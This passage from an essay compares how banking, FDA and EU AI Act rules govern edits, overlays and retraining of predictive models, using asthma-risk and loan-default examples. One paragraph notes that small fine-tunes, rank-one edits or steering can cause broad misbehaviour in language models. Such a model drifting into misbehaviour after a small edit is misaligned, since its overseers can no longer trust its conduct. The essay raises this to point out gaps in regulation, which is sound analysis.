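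To keep the edit, the owners have to write it into the training pipeline as a step that runs after every retraining. They also have to decide whether that step sets the weight to a fixed value or adds a fixed amount to it. Suppose hospitals begin treating asthmatics a little less urgently, and the newly learned weight is −0.60. Setting the weight to +0.99 keeps the predicted risk at 25 per cent, provided the rest of the equation hasn't changed. Adding 1.84, as the original edit in effect did, raises the weight to +1.24 and the risk to 30 per cent. The fixed value is better here, because the doctors' estimate was about patients at home, who aren't affected by a change in hospital care.

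Edits to curves are harder to reapply because new records may lead to different age bins, so the saved scores from an old edit may not fit the new table. An instruction such as "draw a straight line from 81 to 87" can be rerun on any curve, but somebody should check the curve first, since the jump it was meant to smooth may no longer be there.

An output override has the opposite weakness, because it stays in place after retraining has made it unnecessary.

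### British banks and post-model adjustments

Banks have long corrected the output of their models by hand, and their supervisors have written rules for it. In Britain, these rules are in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) changed only one paragraph of it, to make clear that banks don't have to meet SS1/23's expectations to get that permission.

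SS1/23 divides corrections into two types. "Model adjustments" can change any part of a model, including its inputs, assumptions and method, so they cover post-hoc edits. Post-model adjustments are overlays, overrides and other changes to the output.

Suppose a bank fitted its loan model in years of low interest rates, and the model predicts that 2 per cent of borrowers will default next year. Rates have since risen, so the credit staff raise the prediction to 2.5 per cent. Under SS1/23, the bank should justify the adjustment in writing and show decision-makers both figures. For an important model or portfolio, senior management should support the adjustment, and someone with the right authority has to approve it. An independent reviewer checks the reasoning, the data and whether the result is plausible. The reviewer also checks whether the adjustment still suits the bank's current loans,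 and what weakness in the model made it necessary.

The documentation has to include rules for recalculating, reducing and removing the adjustment, and triggers for a fresh validation if it stays in place for long. These rules are meant to prevent the bank from keeping an adjustment it no longer needs. Once the bank has retrained the model on records from years of high rates, the model may predict 2.5 per cent without the adjustment, and a forgotten adjustment would raise that to 3 per cent.

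The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to consider when to rebuild a model instead of adjusting it. An adjustment with a large effect, or repeated adjustments for the same weakness, may mean that the model's design is flawed. SS1/23 gives no number for "large" or "repeated", so each bank has to set its own thresholds. In a policy statement published the same day, the regulator said some banks feared the rules might discourage adjustments, which they considered an important tool. It softened the wording in response and accepted that banks need adjustments, under firm governance, for risks their models miss.

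SS1/23 also sets other expectations that apply to both edits and retraining. It expects documentation to let an independent expert replicate the estimation of any parameter. An edited weight was not estimated, so the bank would have to explain where the number came from. SS1/23 also expects a bank to justify any deliberate caution in a model and keep it consistent with the model's purpose. A similar rule would have made the sepsis physician's preference for false alarms a written policy.

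After a material change, a bank should compare the model's old and new outputs with what actually happened. Comparing individual predictions would also reveal churn.

The policy statement also warns about models that recalibrate themselves, because a series of changes too small to trigger a test can add up to a large one. If monthly retraining raises the average predicted default rate by 0.1 percentage points each time, and the bank tests only changes above 0.5 points, the rate rises by 1.2 points in a year without a test. Small edits to a model could add up in the same way.

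### What the new American guidance leaves to the banks

For fifteen years, American banks worked from guidance called SR 11-7. Under that guidance, they were to track cases in which staff overrode a model and treat frequent overrides as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

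SR 26-2 has very little about adjustments. The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions overlays twice and overrides not at all. In the part on monitoring, the agencies write that a model that no longer performs as expected may warrant "overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment", depending on the bank's policy. In the part on vendor models, they note that a bank's monitoring can support an overlay. They don't ask for removal criteria, for results with and without the overlay, or for a review when one stays in place too long. Their clearest request for a reason is that banks that customise a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate their adjustments.

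The definition of a model leaves another gap because it excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank adds a rule after a credit model to refuse every applicant from a certain category, and treats that rule as separate software, the rule might fall outside the guidance. Under SS1/23 in Britain, overrides count as post-model adjustments, and banks should consider similar controls for complex rules that matter to their business.

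A bank could still apply the general principles of SR 26-2 to an edit. The agencies want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts who are senior enough to get a model changed. They also suggest comparing predictions with outcomes when a model relies heavily on expert judgement. That comparison would work for an edited loan model, but for a rule like the asthma one it would favour the shortcut over the edit.

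The guidance isn't enforceable. The Federal Reserve states that banks won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk by the financial harm that can follow from using models, so an edit that hurts only refused applicants falls outside its main focus.

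The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. In its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced a request for information about these systems. It also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for such systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". It suggests basing the strength of controls on the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By the same reasoning, a one-number edit to a lending model would get more scrutiny than completely retraining a tool that sorts office mail. But most of the framework describes what examiners "may" consider, and it doesn't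 require banks to treat edits in any particular way.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Supervisors let a bank change its model first and review the change afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, generally requires a new authorisation before a manufacturer changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This would make regular retraining very slow, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans. Under the agency's guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024, a plan should have three parts.

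The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on data from new hospitals. It then sets out a protocol, including how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The pass marks for the tests must be fixed beforehand. Finally, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version passes the tests.

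Such a plan is a good record because it sets out the reason for a change and the standard of success before anyone has seen the result. This makes it harder to keep retraining until a model gives the desired results. The plan is better suited to retraining than to correcting a shortcut, though, because a manufacturer can't describe a fault that nobody has found. When doctors discover an unexpected rule in a device already in use, the manufacturer has to determine whether the correction needs a new authorisation, as it would without a plan.

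Retraining under a plan can also bring a shortcut back. If the pneumonia model were a medical device, its plan might allow yearly retraining as long as its AUC on new hospital patients didn't fall by more than 0.01. The developers could edit the asthma weight, get the edit authorised, and retrain a year later. The retrained model would learn the old asthma rule again and pass easily, because the rule predicts survival in hospital. To prevent this, the plan would need to require the developers to restore the edit and to test on invented patients that adding asthma never lowers the predicted risk.

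### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that score people for credit or sort job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must assess whether it meets these requirements before selling it. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, much like changes covered by an FDA plan.

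This definition doesn't depend on the method or size of a change, so an edit to one weight can qualify and a complete retraining that the provider planned may not. Purpose also matters. A hospital that bought software to forecast its costs and then used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first would take on new duties even if it didn't change the model's parameters.

The duties can also pass to a company that uses someone else's system. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that such a company becomes responsible as a provider if it substantially modifies the system or turns it to a high-risk use. A bank that flattens the low-debt curve in a vendor's model should therefore ask whether its edit is a substantial modification. Flattening one stretch of a curve probably leaves the system within the requirements, but an edit that noticeably lowered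 accuracy for one group might not. The bank has to make the first judgment itself, and it has an interest in finding that the change was minor.

Most of these rules don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses, including credit and hiring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, other high-risk deadlines moved to August 2028, while the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The August 2028 date applies to high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic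 and only bought time. Because of the delay, people correcting a model have hardly any examples of how the test for substantial modification is applied in practice.

### Small edits and computing thresholds

The EU uses a different test for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

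A rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at

6 × parameters × tokens

The modified model has the same number of parameters as the original, so the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, another company could train the model on almost 5 trillion more before crossing the threshold. Yet about 3 million tokens of ethical advice, roughly 1.7 million times fewer, were enough to change how a Claude model behaved in Anthropic's tests. Rank-one edits need even less computing. Steering, which can also cause broad misbehaviour, doesn't count as training.

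Small edits with large effects can therefore fall below the threshold, but its purpose is only to determine who has to do a provider's paperwork. A low threshold would turn thousands of people who make minor changes to free models into regulated providers. An edited language model that a bank uses to score loan applicants is also subject to the high-risk rules, which have no computing threshold. The gap is widest for an edited model released for general use, because no high-risk rule applies until somebody puts it to a high-risk use. Regulators could close some of the gap by asking for the results of a fixed set of tests before and after an edit, regardless of how much computing the edit used.

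### Stopgap or part of the model

These rules differ in how long they expect a correction to last:

| Rules | Who decides on the correction | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| SS1/23, post-model adjustments | The bank, with independent review | Until it meets the bank's criteria for removal |
| SR 26-2, overlays | The bank, under its own policy | As long as the bank chooses |
| FDA change plan | The FDA, before the change | Permanently, as part of the device |
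| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, with a new assessment if the change is substantial and unplanned | Permanently, as part of the system |

British supervisors expect a post-model adjustment to be temporary and ask a bank that keeps needing the same one to consider rebuilding the model. That suits the interest-rate adjustment, because the model will eventually learn from records of the new period what staff added by hand. But no later hospital records will show what happens to asthmatics whom hospitals send home, so a team told to replace the asthma edit with a better-trained model would either wait indefinitely or retrain and get the shortcut back.

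The FDA and the EU treat a correction as a new version of the product, which fits the asthma edit better but is a slow way to make a temporary repair. SS1/23 also allows lasting corrections, since a bank can record a model adjustment as part of the model's design and specify how to recalculate it over time. On the day of the edit, the model's owner can decide whether the correction should be temporary or lasting by asking whether the model could ever learn the right answer from future records. If it could, the correction needs an end date; otherwise it belongs in the training pipeline, with a named person who reviews the reason for it.
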